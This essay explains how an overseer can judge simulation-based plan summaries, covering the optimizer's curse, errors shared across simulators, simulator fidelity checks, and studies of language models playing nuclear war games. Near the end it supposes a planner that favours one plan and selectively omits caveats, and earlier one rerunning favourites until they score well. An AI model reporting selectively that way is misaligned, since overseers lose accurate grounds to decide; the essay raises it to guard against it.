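Even when the planner tests every plan fairly, the plan with the best score will probably do worse in reality than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this follows from choosing the highest of several imperfect estimates, even if none is biased. The top plan usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because of luck in the test.

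If ten plans are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1, the highest score will be about 1.54 too high on average. With 100 plans it will be 2.5 too high, and with 1,000 it will be 3.2 too high.

The winner's score is less inflated when the plans really differ. With three equally good plans, it is 0.85 too high on average. When the plans' true values are one standard error apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54 and the planner picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time. When they are three standard errors apart, it falls to 0.07. The overestimate is therefore largest when it matters least which plan is chosen, but it can still mislead a planner that then compares the winner with something else.

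For example, the planner might try ten versions of Plan A that differ only in which street leaves first, and simulate each one 100 times. Every version would really strand 66 people on average. The bridge closes early in three of a typical version's 100 simulations, but the luckiest version will usually have one early closure or none, so its simulated average will be about 20 people. The planner would then report a plan that seems far better than Plan B, which strands 53.

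Fresh runs correct this because the planner chose the winner before drawing them, so the luck that helped it win can't carry over. In another 10,000 runs, the winning version would average about 66. The planner has to leave out the old runs, because combining 100 of them with 100 new ones would give an average of about 43, which still beats Plan B. A planner that keeps rerunning its favourites until one scores well is also selecting on luck.

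Longer tests reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. If the planner tried 1,000 equally good versions of Plan A with 10,000 runs each, the best would still average about 55. A summary should therefore include how many plans the planner compared and whether the winner's figures come from runs made after it was chosen. Where new runs would take too long, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each score towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and moves it further when the test is noisier.

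New runs can make a simulation's estimate more precise, but they can't correct an error in the program that produces them. Smith and Winkler's paper originally gave 0.22 instead of the 0.54 reported above. They explained in a correction that a consultant had pointed out an error in their simulation model (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

### Errors that every run shares

A planner can make a simulator's mistakes worse by choosing plans that benefit from them. In the first version of Chretien's war game, supply routes ran in straight lines through mountains. A planner using that version would have favoured routes through mountains, and those routes would have looked fast in fresh runs too.

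Testing the plan in several simulators catches only the mistakes they don't share. In a 2018 post, RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, points out that two models can be completely independent in design and history and still rest on the same false assumption. Suppose five simulators all find that the bridge closes early in 3 per cent of floods, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If they all took the bridge's strength from the same old survey, and only the survey could be wrong, the chance is still 20 per cent. Agreement between separately written programs does make a coding error less likely, but a summary that cites this agreement should list what the simulators have in common.

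Comparing the simulator with real events is better. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, developed a way to do this without knowing how the simulator works. It needs past scenarios with both real and simulated outcomes. For floods, the outcome could be the share of households that left within an hour of the warning.

Suppose that after one flood, 60 of 100 surveyed households had left within the hour, while the simulator predicted 75 per cent. The survey is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. Lin and colleagues' method takes the largest gap consistent with the data, which is 25 percentage points. It repeats this for every flood and takes a quantile of the gaps. The result could be that the simulator is off by no more than 30 percentage points in nine floods out of ten.

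The plausible ranges will sometimes miss the truth, so the method reads slightly further up the sorted list. If the ranges are right a share $\bar\gamma$ of the time, then to cover a share $\tau$ of scenarios it uses the quantile

$$\bar\gamma\,\tau + (1-\bar\gamma)$$

If the ranges are right 95 per cent of the time, an analyst who wants to cover nine floods in ten uses the 90.5th percentile of the gaps. The analyst can also average the worst gaps, just as conditional value at risk averages the worst runs.

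Lin and colleagues tested how well four language models could simulate people's answers to 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. All four came closer to the real answers than random guessing on more than 80 per cent of the questions, but they did badly on the hardest ones, which an average error would have hidden. These models are now old, so the method matters more here than their scores.

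A town would struggle to use the method for the bridge's closure rate, the number it cares about most. The method needs more than one real observation per scenario, but each flood provides only one, whether or not the bridge closed. The town could pool similar floods, but Plan A's average drops below Plan B's if the closure rate is under 2.35 per cent instead of 3, and distinguishing those two rates would take nearly 3,000 floods. The method also assumes that the next scenario comes from the same population as the past ones, so it guarantees nothing about a flood larger than any on record. A summary can report how well the simulator predicted when people left, but it will have to state that the closure rate is based on engineers' judgement.

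### Do AI players behave like people?

War games need a simulated enemy as well as a simulated world, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about whether language models can play the enemy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

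Panda and Reddie (2026) respond in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games produce data about language models, not about the people who would fight a war. They suspect the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to back down or accept defeat.

The rules of the game may matter as much as the training data. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis that AI players repeatedly settled without war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side an explicit goal to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, while Payne's players chose from a list, so they can't tell which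 difference mattered.

A summary can faithfully report thousands of simulated games and still be wrong about the world. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so running more games repeats the same errors. In the Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the simulated world. A summary could truthfully report that France invaded in 100 per cent of runs, but that figure would reflect the model's bias.

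On the other side of the dispute, Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, used hundreds of AI runs to study conflicts involving the United States, China and Russia. The models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they faced losing a campaign, not when their state was about to collapse, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay reports that exercises with human players pointed to similar conclusions. But he had also given the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, so the agreement may come partly from shared sources, as it would if five simulators used the same survey of the bridge.

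The most direct comparison is an older study by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024). *Human vs. Machine* gave the same US–China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Such insensitivity would be a serious fault in a planner's simulated enemy. In the CSIS games about Taiwan, American aircraft losses varied widely mainly because teams played differently, and a model that plays every commander alike would hide much of that variation.

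Current models may vary more, but researchers don't always check. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which uses AI players to simulate a crisis over Greenland, acknowledges that it has no direct human baseline. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that AI players would ever compare well with people, partly because people bring grudges, preferences and forgetfulness to a game. That prediction seems too strong given how fast the models change, but a test should look for those traits.

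The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Payne thinks AI simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning, and Keay wants it to map possible paths, not predict outcomes. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a war-gaming practitioner, recommends running a scenario thousands of times before people play it. Matlin's *Position* (2026) would bar any game that uses language models from informing plans unless it has an auditable safety case.

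An enemy move that turns up in even one AI game can be worth preparing for. A claim that the enemy made that move in 70 per cent of games needs much more support. The summary should name the model that played the enemy, report whether anyone had compared it with human players, and show how the result changed with a different model or instructions. The same applies if a language model decides which simulated residents ignore a flood warning.

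### Outcomes missing from the log

Suppose a table shows that the upstream dam failed in none of the 10,000 runs. This is evidence that the simulated risk is small only if the simulator can make the dam fail. If the program contains no dam, the table should read "not simulated" instead of zero.

The log can also miss an outcome because each run ends too soon. Suppose Plan A sends 8,000 people to a school with room for 3,000, and each run ends when the last car crosses the bridge. The log would record all 8,000 as safe, and a replay would stop at the same point.

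Nobody can list everything a simulator omits, but the overseer's staff can start with real disasters. Shepherd and colleagues cite a proposal to treat past disasters as a test laboratory for rare extremes. For the town, the staff could take ten past evacuations, list everything that went wrong in each, and check whether the simulator could have produced and recorded it. This won't reveal a danger that has never occurred. For war games, Matlin lists a "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of using language models. Such a failure could keep a surprise attack like Van Riper's out of the log.

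The summary should mention an omission if it affects one plan more than the other, or if the overseer could prepare for it. A dam failure that would cut the inland road should be mentioned because it counts against Plan B. One that would flood both routes equally wouldn't change the choice between the plans, but it might be a reason to send boats.

### Can caveats bury the finding?

A summary that explained all these problems in full could leave the overseer unable to decide. Shepherd and colleagues warn that estimates of uncertainty about regional climate can accumulate until they hinder planning. Readers may also ignore careful wording. Panda and Reddie note that Payne qualified his results more carefully than most headlines about them suggested.

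Both problems are reasons to keep caveats short and specific. "All models are uncertain" applies equally to every plan and gives the overseer nothing to act on. A caveat is more useful if it includes the point at which the decision would change. For the evacuation page, four sentences would do:

> The planner narrowed 40 plans to these two, then ran new simulations of both. Nobody has been able to check the 3 per cent rate of early bridge closures against real floods. If the true rate is below 2.35 per cent, Plan A strands fewer people on average than Plan B. The simulator does not include the upstream dam, whose failure would cut the inland road.

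The fire chief can act on each of the last three. For example, an engineer could give a second opinion on the bridge, and someone could call the dam.

Short caveats give the writer another chance to be selective. A planner that favours Plan A could mention the dam and leave out the bridge, so the overseer should require a line on each subject in every summary and keep the full list of assumptions with the run log. Standard lines can become boilerplate that nobody reads, so each one should contain a number or a named omission that applies to the plan.
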